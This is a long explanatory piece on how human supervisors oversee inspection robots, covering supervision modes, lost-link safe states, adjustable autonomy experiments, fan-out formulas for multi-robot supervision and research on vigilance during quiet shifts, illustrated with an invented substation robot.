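Once the robot has the whole plan, the supervisor's main decision is whether to let it continue. Hector's "supervisory" mode displays the planned path and a list of tasks with their status. The supervisor can pause or stop the mission, skip a task or go back to the previous one. The robot may also ask the supervisor to confirm something it has detected. To change anything else, the supervisor has to halt the mission first. If the substation robot used this screen, a supervisor who wanted ten extra minutes at one cable connection would probably have to interrupt the round.

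Underwater, watching the robot rather than steering it may be the only practical choice. JPT's *Supervised Autonomy Bridges the Gap in ROV Inspections* described a cable-free vehicle that OneSubsea was developing around 2018 to inspect equipment from one to three metres away. The vehicle sent data through the water by sound, at 100 kilobits a second over a kilometre in tests. The delay and low bandwidth ruled out joystick control, so the supervisor was to monitor the vehicle, change the plan if the data were not useful, and decide whether the equipment needed repair. The supervisor might have seconds or minutes to redirect the vehicle, but the repair decision could wait a week if no expensive ship was standing by.

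Knowing when to step in is difficult. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once in each. They mostly reacted to visible trouble, such as the robot stopping, running up against a wall or returning to areas it had already explored. Novices stepped in earliest, and with their help the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it did alone. It did cover more with help from intermediate and experienced participants, although only five people counted as experienced.

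In one tunnel the robot did better without human help. It made its serious mistake late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. A robot walking smoothly in the wrong direction may not attract attention the way a stuck robot does. At the substation, a robot could similarly skip a row of transformers without slowing down, so the supervisor needs to watch the list of completed points as closely as the video.

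Before a watched mission, the supervisor checks the route, sets limits such as the minimum battery charge, and decides how long the robot may have trouble before someone intervenes. Afterwards, the supervisor compares the data with the list of 60 points and repeats the inspection of any that are missing.

### Management by exception

Under management by exception, the supervisor can do other work until the robot requests input. DroneDeploy, which makes software for managing inspection robots, provides a channel for this on Spot. When the robot meets a problem that needs human input, it publishes a question with a set of possible answers, and the supervisor picks one. This is quick, but the supervisor can choose only from answers the designers thought of.

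How much time a supervisor has to respond depends on the machine. The substation robot can stand still while its supervisor finishes a telephone call, but its rounds fill the whole night, so a ten-minute wait puts it five inspection points behind. The supervisor of a flying robot may not have time to finish the call. According to Emesent's *Operational failsafes*, when a drone's hardware fails, the onboard system tries to reach a safe state while the operator, if it is safe to do so, takes manual control, lands and disarms the motors immediately. The operator may have to take over a damaged aircraft moments after doing something else, such as reading email.

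Much of the decision-making therefore happens before the mission. Boston Dynamics' *Autowalk Service* lets the person who prepares a route specify, for each action, what the robot should do if it fails. Somebody also has to choose the alert limits. If a loose joint's temperature stayed below the limit on a cold night, the supervisor would get no alert about it during the round.

The alert must also reach somebody. According to Boston Dynamics' *Release notes*, Spot can tap its front-left foot twice when it discovers an anomaly. That may be useful on a factory floor, but at an unstaffed substation nobody would see it.

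Most of the 27 participants in the tunnel experiment preferred the robot to ask for help, and novices had the strongest preference. More experienced participants were more willing to help without being asked. Such unrequested help has some value because a robot can ask only about problems it recognises, and it would not have asked about the wrong passage. Management by exception is also the usual starting point when one person supervises several robots, but that person is then even less likely to notice a problem the robots do not recognise.

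### Unattended missions

An unattended mission needs a planned response to every foreseeable problem before the robot leaves its dock. Spot, for example, can return to the dock and try again later. This works for a temporary obstacle such as a parked van, but if the obstacle is permanent, such as a new fence, every attempt will fail until a person changes the route.

Even here, the supervisor usually has to drive the robot at some stage, but only once for hundreds of rounds. Cognite's *Autowalk missions* describes how a person drives Spot along the route to record it, and may go back and forth several times to make the map more accurate. The person can then replay the recording to check that the robot follows the route alone.

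The supervisor does the rest of the work in the morning. This takes about two hours for the night's readings, and the supervisor also has to check for any that are missing, because a missing picture of a joint is not evidence that the joint is sound. The delay can be serious because if the robot photographs an overheated connection in the first few minutes of the night, the fault has almost eight more hours to develop before anyone looks.

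Supervisors remain responsible for a robot even when they are not watching it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a nuclear case in which the robot inspects autonomously, but people define the mission's goals and remain responsible for supervising safety. When a robot runs unattended, they have to exercise most of that responsibility in advance by choosing its limits and fallback rules.

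### When the radio link drops

A *safe state* is the condition a robot enters by itself when it cannot continue, such as stopping, landing or returning to its dock. Losing the radio link is the clearest test of this, because the supervisor can no longer correct a bad choice. Fisher and colleagues warn that an aircraft without a link could, in the worst case, become an "uncontrolled missile", so it needs onboard systems that can take over.

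A legged robot that loses contact can simply sit down and power off, which Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes as Spot's standard behaviour. This prevents it from walking into anybody, but may leave it on an access road or somewhere nobody can reach it. The optional AutoReturn function instead makes Spot walk back along its recent path to try to regain contact.

AutoReturn has its own risks because the robot walks when nobody can supervise it. The user can limit how far it goes, but the limit is a straight-line distance from where the return began, so a winding path can be much longer. If Spot becomes trapped, it may keep trying until its battery is nearly empty.

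A separate emergency-stop timer can also cut the return short. Boston Dynamics advises users to keep this timer as short as possible, but warns that AutoReturn may not work well with a short one. For example, if the timer allows 20 seconds without contact and the robot walks at one metre a second, the robot can walk back at most 20 metres before it sits down. If the nearest good signal is 40 metres away, the robot will stop before reaching it.

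The five arrangements need different rules for a lost signal. Under teleoperation, the robot has no further instructions, so it should stop or retrace its steps. In assisted driving, it still has a destination, so it could finish the leg and wait there, which makes sense if the waypoint is known to have a good signal.

On a watched mission, the robot has the whole plan on board and could finish the round without a link to the supervisor, but the operating organisation may have approved the mission only because a person would be watching. If the robot carries on after losing the link, the mission becomes unattended without anybody having decided that it should. The on-screen stop button offers no protection, because its signal travels over the same link. Fabian and von Stryk advise using Hector's on-screen emergency stop only in non-critical situations, because it relies on ordinary network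 transmission. The robot should therefore stop by itself after a short grace period.

Under management by exception, a supervisor who hears nothing from the robot cannot tell whether it is working normally or out of contact. The control room therefore needs a regular signal from the robot and an alarm that sounds when the signal stops. An unattended robot can do without the link during its round, but somebody should receive an alarm if it has not docked by a set time.

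In all five arrangements, a person must decide in advance what the robot will do if the link fails. The supervisor on duty may not have chosen this setting and may not know what it is.

### When there is liquid on the floor

Fisher and colleagues imagine a robot that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and detects what looks like a leak, with liquid slowly approaching it. The robot may have no sensor that can distinguish a harmful spill from water. It could analyse the liquid or move away and carry on, and somebody has to decide whom it should inform.

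At the substation, the liquid could be a dark patch of rainwater or insulating oil beside a transformer, spreading towards the robot's path. The robot described earlier steps around a puddle and logs the detour. That is the right way to walk, but it could be a serious inspection failure because the robot has treated a possible leak as an obstacle.

A supervisor who is steering may notice the patch and stop to look more closely, or may be too busy with the robot's footing to see it. In assisted driving, the supervisor has more time to study the picture but may be looking at the next waypoint. If the robot's path bends unexpectedly on a watched mission, the supervisor can pause the round to find out why.

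The supervisor cannot smell or touch the patch, so seeing it is not enough to identify it. But they can compare it with the picture from two hours earlier, check whether it has rained, and send the robot to read the transformer's oil gauge. If they are still unsure, a technician has to check the patch in person.

Under management by exception, none of this happens unless someone has set the robot to call about unexplained liquid. The main difference between the two failures is that a timer can detect a lost link, but software has to recognise that the liquid matters. The same is true in an unattended mission, but there is nobody to call. The robot can at best photograph the patch, keep clear of it and put the picture at the top of the morning's list. The operating organisation may decide that this is too slow for a suspected oil leak and arrange for someone to be on call.

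A sensible set of rules for the invented substation might look like this:

| Arrangement | If the link drops | If there is unexplained liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | By preset rule, the robot sits down or retraces its path | The supervisor decides; the robot stands clear of the liquid |
| Assisted driving | By preset rule, the robot finishes the leg and waits | The supervisor decides; the robot waits at a dry waypoint |
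| Mission watched live | By preset rule, the robot stops after a short grace period | The supervisor pauses the round; the robot backs away and waits |
| Management by exception | By preset rule, the robot continues until it needs an answer, then docks | The robot backs away and calls; the supervisor decides |
| Unattended mission | By preset rule, the robot finishes the round and docks | By preset rule, the robot photographs the liquid, keeps clear and docks |

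The safe state for one failure can be wrong for the other. Sitting down is a reasonable response to a lost link, but not in the path of spreading oil. If both failures happen together, a robot that retraces its steps may walk into oil that has since spread across its path. Boston Dynamics similarly warns that Spot may end up in a worse place if its surroundings have changed since it passed.

### Changing the level during a mission

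The substation robot could walk its rounds under management by exception, with the supervisor taking over for five minutes to examine the liquid. This is *adjustable autonomy*, in which the level of autonomy changes during a mission. Researchers also call it variable, sliding or dynamic autonomy, sometimes with slightly different meanings. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers and proposes a common definition, in which the level varies during operation in response to changes in context.

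A designer must decide who can change the autonomy level. Only the supervisor can change it under human initiative, and only the software can under robot initiative. Under mixed initiative both can, so each can overrule the other.

Human initiative is the simplest to understand, but it requires a supervisor who is free to act and willing to use both modes. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), 16 people inspected a simulated radiation site with a robot that they could switch between autonomy and teleoperation. One participant never used autonomy, saying she had "zero trust in any robot system".

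Software that can switch autonomy levels by itself offers a backup if the supervisor is overloaded or out of contact. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a disaster robot that a person drives when the connection is good and that becomes more autonomous when the connection is poor. But they also ask who should be accountable if control changes unexpectedly. That question would be very hard to answer without a record of who or what was in control at each moment, though the record alone would not answer it.

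### Do switchable levels work better than fixed ones?

Chiou tested this with 23 people who drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Each person completed the course once using only a joystick, once only clicking on destinations (apart from brief help if the robot got stuck), and once free to switch between the two. In one part of the maze, noise in the laser readings hampered the robot's own navigation. In another, participants had to decide whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object, which distracted them from driving.

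In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) later tested a real robot with 12 people in a university building. They compared joystick control with human initiative and mixed initiative.

| Experiment | Control | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload score (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou, simulated maze | Joystick only | 430 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
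| | Destinations only | 484 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| | Person may switch | 414 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |
| Chiou and colleagues, real building | Joystick only | 366 s | 0.25 | 38.9 |
| | Person may switch | 328 s | 0.08 | 25.9 |
| | Person or software may switch | 350 s | 0.08 | 29.9 |

In the maze, participants finished faster when they could switch modes than when they had to stay in either one. Compared with the joystick alone, switching saved only 16 seconds but reduced collisions by about three quarters. Participants found switching more demanding than clicking on destinations, perhaps because they had to keep judging which mode to use. In the real building, switching was again faster than the joystick and felt easier, but the difference in collisions could have been due to chance.

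The maze's design favoured switching, because each fixed mode was bound to perform poorly on some stretch. On a route that suited the robot throughout, the option to switch might add nothing. But the experiment does show that trained people can choose well and quickly enough for the benefits of switching to outweigh the burden of choosing.

However, participants did not always switch modes for good reasons. They switched about ten times per run on average, and one did so 37 times, taking the joystick at almost every corner. The number of switches did not correlate significantly with finishing time. Chiou suggests that some switching reflected personality, trust or a liking for control. Frequent takeovers in a supervisor's log are therefore weak evidence that the robot needed them.

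Mixed initiative has a less consistent record. Sixteen of the maze participants returned seven months later and tried a version in which the software, as well as the operator, could switch autonomy levels. Their average time fell from 418.5 to 374.2 seconds, and they found the task easier. But they had driven the same maze before, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run.

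In the real building, mixed initiative was not significantly faster than either the joystick or human initiative. The reason lies in how the software judged performance. It calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination on an ideal route and subtracted its actual speed. It then smoothed the shortfall, so that a brief pause would not trigger a switch:

new error = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous error

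An early version switched whenever this error exceeded 0.07 metres a second. The software capped the shortfall at 0.1, so a robot that stopped completely would reach the threshold after about 20 consecutive updates. This version switched far too often. The later version used graded categories instead of a single cut-off, and it did not switch while the robot was reversing, because a reversing robot is often recovering from a problem.

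Even the improved software could not distinguish a driver who was neglecting the robot from one who had found something interesting. When some participants left the ideal route to read a hazard sign more clearly, the software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomy, and the participants switched back. Chiou and colleagues call this back-and-forth a conflict for control. Runs averaged about 15 switches, compared with nine when only the person could switch. The more often the software intervened, the longer the task took, although Chiou and colleagues note that it may have intervened more with people who were already struggling.

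This is a particular problem for inspection, where leaving the route to look at something may be the most valuable thing a supervisor does. If the substation supervisor took over to examine the dark patch, similar software could treat the stop as a delay and send the robot to the next gauge. It would be safer if the software could offer to resume the round but left the supervisor in control until the supervisor accepted or the link failed.

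### Losing track of the mode

When a robot has several modes, its supervisor can make a *mode error*, which means giving a command that would be right in a different mode. Hector's gamepad, for example, has separate settings for driving and for moving the arm, and a reverse setting that swaps forwards and backwards. A supervisor who forgets that reverse is on could try to back away from the liquid and drive into it instead.

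Supervisors can become confused about the robot's mode because they forgot a change, or because the software or a colleague made it. Hector's designers try to prevent this by changing the colours of the entire screen: blue for autonomous, orange for teleoperation, a redder shade for manipulation and bluish green for safe. A smaller indicator shows the gamepad setting. This seems better than a single word in a corner, but Fabian and von Stryk do not report an experiment comparing the number of mode errors with and without the colours.

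Announcing a change of mode may not be enough to prevent confusion. In the mixed-initiative maze experiment, an alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message marked every switch by the software. Chiou and colleagues used the same software and interface in the real building, and still reported confusion as control went back and forth. Participants could learn the robot's current mode from the announcements, but not why it had changed or whether it was about to change again.

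Some mode settings may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. AutoReturn, which walks the robot back if its link drops, works only for the user who enabled it. After a shift change, the new supervisor could reasonably believe that the function is still on, but unless they have enabled it themselves, the robot will sit down where it is and switch itself off. The handover should therefore include what the robot will do if it loses contact, as well as where it is and what it has found.

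## How many robots can one person supervise?

Following one robot's position, findings and mode can take all of a supervisor's attention. But if the robot mostly operates without help, the supervisor has time to spare, and the operating organisation may want to assign them more robots. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise at acceptable performance. Engineers can estimate it from two measurements on a single robot, but the simplest estimate is usually too high.

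### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) compared turning away from a robot to a delay in its radio signal. A person who leaves robot A to help robot B delays their control of A, and A becomes less effective as the delay grows. A teleoperated robot fails almost at once, while a fully autonomous one carries on as before.

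Besides neglect time, the period for which a robot can work acceptably without attention, the estimate needs *interaction time*, which is how long a supervisor must spend on the robot to restore acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two into "robot attention demand", the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

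Fan-out is 1 divided by this share, so if each robot takes a tenth of a person's time, the person can handle ten. (Olsen and Goodrich actually wrote "interaction effort", because nobody can see exactly when a person starts thinking about a robot.)

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, wrote the same formula in a form that is easier to picture:

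fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works unattended, the supervisor can help as many others as fit into its neglect time. The "+ 1" counts the unattended robot.

Suppose each robot works for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. While one robot works, the supervisor can help nine others, so the fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10.

This calculation assumes that the robots are identical, that none depends on another, and that they ask for help in perfect rotation. It also leaves the supervisor no rest, because ten robots at 3 minutes each fill the whole 30-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies that found people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes up 10% of the supervisor's time, so a 70% limit would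 allow seven.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. A drone that needs attention every 5 minutes could share a supervisor with one of the robots in the example, but not with two, because helping both would take 6 minutes.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Halving the substation robot's speed might almost double its fan-out, but it would also halve the number of points the robot inspects per hour. A buyer comparing fan-out figures therefore also needs to know how much work each robot does.

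### Time spent waiting for the supervisor

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a robot in trouble spends waiting. It may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another robot, or it may wait because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. (The time the supervisor then takes to understand the problem is part of interaction time.) Their formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

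If each robot in the example stands still for 6 minutes before the supervisor turns to it, the fan-out falls from 10 to 27/(3 + 6) + 1 = 4. An alarm that cut the wait to 1 minute would raise the fan-out to 7 without any change to the robots.

To measure how long robots actually wait for their supervisor, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Unexpected events forced the participants to change their plans seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each participant had one of four kinds of software support. The simplest was a table of times and targets. The most automated armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

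Problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while a participant worked on a problem. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with the others.

One version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Control room supervisors who are given a planning tool could have the same problem.

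Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply directly to a substation. The more useful finding is that unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues, which suggests improving the alarms before speeding up each interaction.

The revised formula is also rather cautious. It counts waiting as part of the supervisor's workload, but a supervisor who has not noticed a stopped robot is free to do other things. With four robots in the example, each cycle lasts 36 minutes, and the supervisor spends only 12 of those minutes helping robots. The supervisor would have time for a fifth robot if the operating organisation could accept two robots sometimes standing still at once. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

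### When several robots call at once

The perfect rotation in the example is unlikely in practice. Suppose each robot needs help 10% of the time, at random moments. When one robot in a team of four stops, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other three already needs help. In a team of ten, the chance is 61%. The real figures would be higher, because a robot that has to wait for help needs it for longer.

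A single problem can also stop many robots at once. Heavy snow may block the paths at ten substations in the same hour, and a faulty software update or a failed radio network could stop every robot within minutes. The supervisor might then receive ten calls at once after a week with hardly any.

The average share of time a person spends helping robots does not show how many robots that person can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while it learned to handle objects, and estimated that ten such robots would keep one person busy for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes staggering the robots' work and queuing the remaining alerts, but it did not test this with several robots. Staggered rounds would spread out routine calls from substations,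 but they would not help much in a snowstorm, when many robots could need help at once.

A person or the software also has to decide which robot gets help first. Olsen and Goodrich discuss three methods. The screen can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent case waiting. The supervisor can choose from a summary of all the robots, which takes longer as the team grows. The software can also rank the robots by need, which works only if the ranking is good. If it ranks them by lack of progress, for example, a robot with a broken wheel could stay at the top of the list all night, even though it is best left until morning.

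*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent ranking method, Fleet-DAgger, which directs people to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. The method assumes a supervisor can switch between robots immediately, and it ignores network delays. The review concludes that it is still unclear how to guarantee timely help across a fleet of humanoid robots.

### Time to look at the findings

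For inspection robots, the biggest omission from the fan-out calculation may be the time spent checking findings. If the substation robot's one call a night takes 10 minutes, the robot works unattended for the other 470 minutes of its eight hours, and its fan-out is 470/10 + 1 = 48. But checking its 240 readings at 30 seconds each takes another two hours.

| What the supervisor does for each robot | Minutes per night | Robots if busy all the time | Robots if busy 70% of the time |
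|---|---|---|---|
| Answers one call | 10 | 48 | 33 |
| Answers one call and checks 24 readings | 22 | 21 | 15 |
| Answers one call and checks all 240 readings | 130 | 3 | 2 |

The same robot therefore allows a fan-out of 48 or 3, depending on who looks at the images. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 48, but to approach that number the operating organisation would have to trust software to choose which images a person sees, or employ someone else to check them.

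### What extra robots do to the supervisor

The formulas also treat interaction time as fixed, but it tends to grow with the number of robots. A supervisor who switches to another robot has to work out where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this effort is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If switching lengthened each interaction in the first example from 3 minutes to 4.5, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 7, not counting any waiting. Supervising a mix of robot types makes switching harder, because the supervisor also has to remember what each type can do.

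*Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) reviews experiments on how the number of robots affects the people supervising them. In one, participants used two, four or eight robots to inspect areas on a map, and workload rose significantly at eight. In another, where the task was transporting materials, workload was already significantly higher at four. In a third, increasing the team from four robots to eight raised workload and reduced situational awareness.

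These results do not suggest one safe number of robots for every task. Wong and Seet expect workload to rise especially steeply when the supervisor has to coordinate the robots with one another. Robots at separate substations have an advantage because they don't get in each other's way.

Overloaded people cope in ways that can hide the overload. According to Wong and Seet, they may settle for the first workable plan or drop some tasks entirely, occasionally including important ones. An overloaded supervisor of substation robots might keep them all walking but only glance at the thermal images. The night's log could still look normal, because an unstudied image doesn't set off an alert the way a stopped robot does.

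Automation can take over some of the work, but the supervisor may then lose track of what is happening. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser studied automation that adapts to its user, in a simulated reconnaissance mission with ground and air vehicles. Wong and Seet describe a comparison involving this kind of automation, in which software helped people recognise targets only when their performance fell below a set level. Participants noticed more changes and had a lower workload with this help than with constant help or none.

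Reducing the number of robots may not immediately reduce a supervisor's workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found signs that workload stayed high while the number of robots slowly fell, although performance hardly changed. The experiment tested only monitoring, not problem-solving. Still, a supervisor whose robots return to their docks one by one may not be ready for a difficult new task as soon as fewer robots are active.

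### One supervisor underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a Pentagon competition that ended in 2021, was an early large test of one person supervising several robots. Competing teams sent robots to search tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. In the final, each team could have only one human supervisor during its one-hour runs.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the two wheeled and two legged robots used by Team MARBLE, which came third. The robots had to keep exploring when they lost contact, so the team built each one to work without help. The supervisor's screen showed a combined map with the goal and planned path of each robot in range.

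During the 60-minute prize run, the supervisor intervened five times. With four robots, that is one intervention per 48 minutes of robot time. If each intervention took 2 minutes, the simple formula would give a fan-out of about 24, but the supervisor also had to validate possible finds from images the robots sent back. The supervisor could correct a find's type and location before submitting it for points.

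Other teams also gave their robots more independence as the competition went on. Biggie and colleagues report that Team CSIRO's supervisor at first manually directed the robots from point to point, and that the team later added software that let them explore automatically. Team CERBERUS, which used ground and flying robots, merged their maps into one and shared it with the whole team. The largest team in the competition had up to 12 robots, according to *MOSAIC*.

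### Four robots in a quarry

*MOSAIC* offers a more recent and more detailed measurement. In February 2025, its developers used a wet, snowy quarry in Switzerland to simulate a search for minerals on the Moon. One operator, who could not see the site directly, marked points of interest on a shared map. The robots chose among these points, walked or drove to them and took measurements.

The paper's summary mentions five robots, but only four took part in the final 40-minute mission because water had damaged one earlier in the test campaign. The summary reports three main results, using definitions from *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators for Multi-Robot Lunar and Planetary Field Tests* (Richter, Oberacker and colleagues, 2026).

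| Result | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 82.3% of tasks completed | Completed tasks ÷ assigned tasks; here, 14 of 17 measurements | Exploring and mapping |
| Autonomy ratio of 86% | 1 − attention demand | The operator's monitoring time |
| Operator workload of 78.2% | Time the operator spent on the robots ÷ mission time | How hard the work felt |

The robots were largely autonomous even though the operator was busy for more than three quarters of the mission, because the autonomy ratio covers fewer of the operator's activities than the workload does. The autonomy ratio counted only teleoperation (31.4% of the mission) and troubleshooting (19.5%) as human attention. The workload also included active monitoring (27.3%).

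An autonomy ratio of 86% means an attention demand of 14%, which would give a fan-out of about seven. But with four robots, the operator was already past the 70% mark. If the work grew in proportion to the number of robots, a fifth would have left the operator almost no free time.

A high autonomy ratio also does not mean that the robots were always working, because time that a robot spent planning its next task counted as both autonomous time and downtime. Downtime made up 52% of the mission, or 37.8% excluding one robot whose software had recorded its work incorrectly.

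The workload was unusually high because the only robot that could detect rocks automatically was damaged, so the operator had to mark the targets by hand. A software and network fault also stopped the Spot robot from working autonomously at first. Without these problems, the same person might have managed more robots. But faults are common in field robotics, and a staffing plan that works only when every robot is working properly would leave the supervisor too little time to deal with failures.

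Besides the operator, science experts at a second workstation checked the data and chose the exact spots to measure, and safety operators were present in the quarry. An inspection company that copied this arrangement would need people to do the equivalent jobs, even if only one of them had the title of supervisor.

### Adding people as well as robots

For longer missions, *MOSAIC* recommends reducing the workload below 78% so that the operator is still attentive when something fails. It suggests having software manage a task queue, so that the operator does not have to keep deciding which problem is most urgent. It also suggests adding a second person who does only teleoperation, because precise driving makes it hard to watch the other robots and was the largest part of the operator's work in the quarry.

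The developers next aim to run about ten robots with two or three operators. That is three to five robots per person, roughly the ratio they have already tried. They expect to manage a larger team mainly by dividing the work among more people.

*HELP* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a system for training robots, in which two people typically supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots, resets them between attempts and can flag one that needs help. The system then notifies a teleoperator, who takes control remotely. Software can also request a takeover.

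This works out at six robots per person, but the floor operator is in the same room as the robots and can see them directly, which the supervisor of twelve substations could not do. The division of work could still suit inspection, with one person watching the fleet and its findings while another drives any robot that gets stuck. Somebody would then be watching the other robots during a long takeover.

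### Permitted and demonstrated ratios

For drones, the regulator also limits how many one person may fly. Under the US rules for small drones, a pilot may fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. A proposed rule would replace many such case-by-case permissions for flights beyond visual line of sight. The number of drones that a waiver allows one pilot to fly is a *permitted ratio*, and it applies to the operation the regulator assessed, under the waiver's conditions.

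A *demonstrated ratio* is the number of robots one person has supervised in a trial with measured results. In the quarry and in Team MARBLE's prize run, one person supervised four robots for an hour or less. The permitted ratio can be much higher because the regulator may be relying on the drones to land safely by themselves.

A supervisor running twenty inspection drones may need to land them all when the wind suddenly rises. If each drone has ten minutes of battery left and takes three minutes to guide down, the supervisor can land only three. The other seventeen have to reach a safe state by themselves, so safety depends far more on the automatic landing system than on the supervisor. A legged robot in the same position could usually stand and wait, so a number of robots per supervisor that works on the ground may not be safe in the air.

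An organisation with permission to fly twenty drones still has to find out how many its own supervisors can handle. Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure this. The first is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. The second is to give a person more robots than anyone could manage and count how many, on average, are working acceptably.

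For inspection, either test should also count the faults the supervisor misses, since a fleet can keep moving while nobody studies its images. The test should include several robots failing at once and last a full shift, because attention declines and a person who can supervise ten robots at the start may not be able to by the end.

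## Can supervisors stay aware through a long, quiet mission?

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss faint echoes late in their watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a plain clock face and a pointer that jumped forward one step every second. The pointer jumped two steps twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. Mackworth reported in 1948 that watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

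Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the *vigilance decrement*. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the decline usually comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. In very demanding tasks, it can appear after only five minutes, according to *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020).

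A single round at the invented substation takes two hours, as long as Mackworth's full test, and the supervisor has four rounds to complete. If the supervisor's attention faded as quickly as it did in that test, most of the loss would come before the robot reached its 16th inspection point. But the supervisor monitors images, maps and alerts rather than a single pointer, and software does part of the job. Whether the supervisor's attention declines in the same way depends on what causes the decline, and psychologists disagree about that.

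### Why attention fades

The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that watching is hard work, even though it looks like idleness, because steady attention drains a limited pool of mental resources. If they are right, attention should decline faster when the target is subtle, such as a faint oil stain in poor light, or when the software makes many mistakes and the supervisor has to check it more closely. Switching between different kinds of task might let some of the resources recover.

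A rival explanation is that supervisors lose awareness because they have too little to do. A bored supervisor's attention drifts to a phone or to private thoughts (mind-wandering). Kelley and colleagues call this state underload and warn that it leaves a person with less mental capacity for a sudden increase in demand. If this is right, supervisors should do worst in the quietest hours, and a call from the robot at four in the morning should be harder to handle than the same call on a busy evening.

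Tired people may also lower their standards to save effort. If so, a supervisor will probably approve more of the software's suggestions without looking at them as the night goes on.

Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock attributes it to dull displays that give the watcher no control. Real workers also often get breaks. Warm replied that automation keeps turning active jobs into monitoring jobs, no matter how good the display is.

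Two drone simulations that Wohleber and colleagues describe give some support to Hancock. In the first, from 2005, participants became worse at noticing threat warnings during a task of about half an hour. In a 2007 follow-up, participants who detected a threat could also destroy it, and the decline disappeared. Being able to act on what they found seems to have kept them interested. The supervisor of an inspection robot can sometimes act by ordering a second image, but nearly all of the 240 readings call for no action.

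### Four hours with very little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles during a quiet four-hour watch. The participants were aged 19 to 32, and just under half had military experience.

Software planned the routes and divided the work among the vehicles. Each participant chose areas to search, identified targets and approved attacks on hostile ones. The vehicles needed almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target appeared each hour. The system prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

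Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, their phones and a spare screen with internet access. The researchers filmed them and sorted every moment into one of three states. *Directed* attention meant only watching or using the control screen. *Divided* attention meant watching the screen while doing something else, such as eating or chatting. *Distracted* meant not watching the screen at all.

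On average, participants spent 34% of the time in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% distracted. Directed attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off. But participants generally reacted faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, perhaps because they had become more practised.

They also made work for themselves by creating extra searches and revising plans the software had already made. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that the simulation needed human input only 5% of the time, but participants were busy for 11% of the time. That figure was about the same whether prompts came every 10 minutes or every 30. Those who did more of this extra work found targets sooner, but their changes kept interrupting the automatic tracking, so the vehicles became worse at following targets they had already found. A bored substation supervisor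 who kept adjusting the robot's route might similarly stay awake but make the inspection worse.

The best performer was a 19-year-old student who gave the screen her undivided attention for three quarters of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% less, although he was distracted for almost a third of it. He spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant but turned back to his own mission roughly 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with did much worse. When he looked at his screen, she tended to look at a project on her laptop instead of her own mission.

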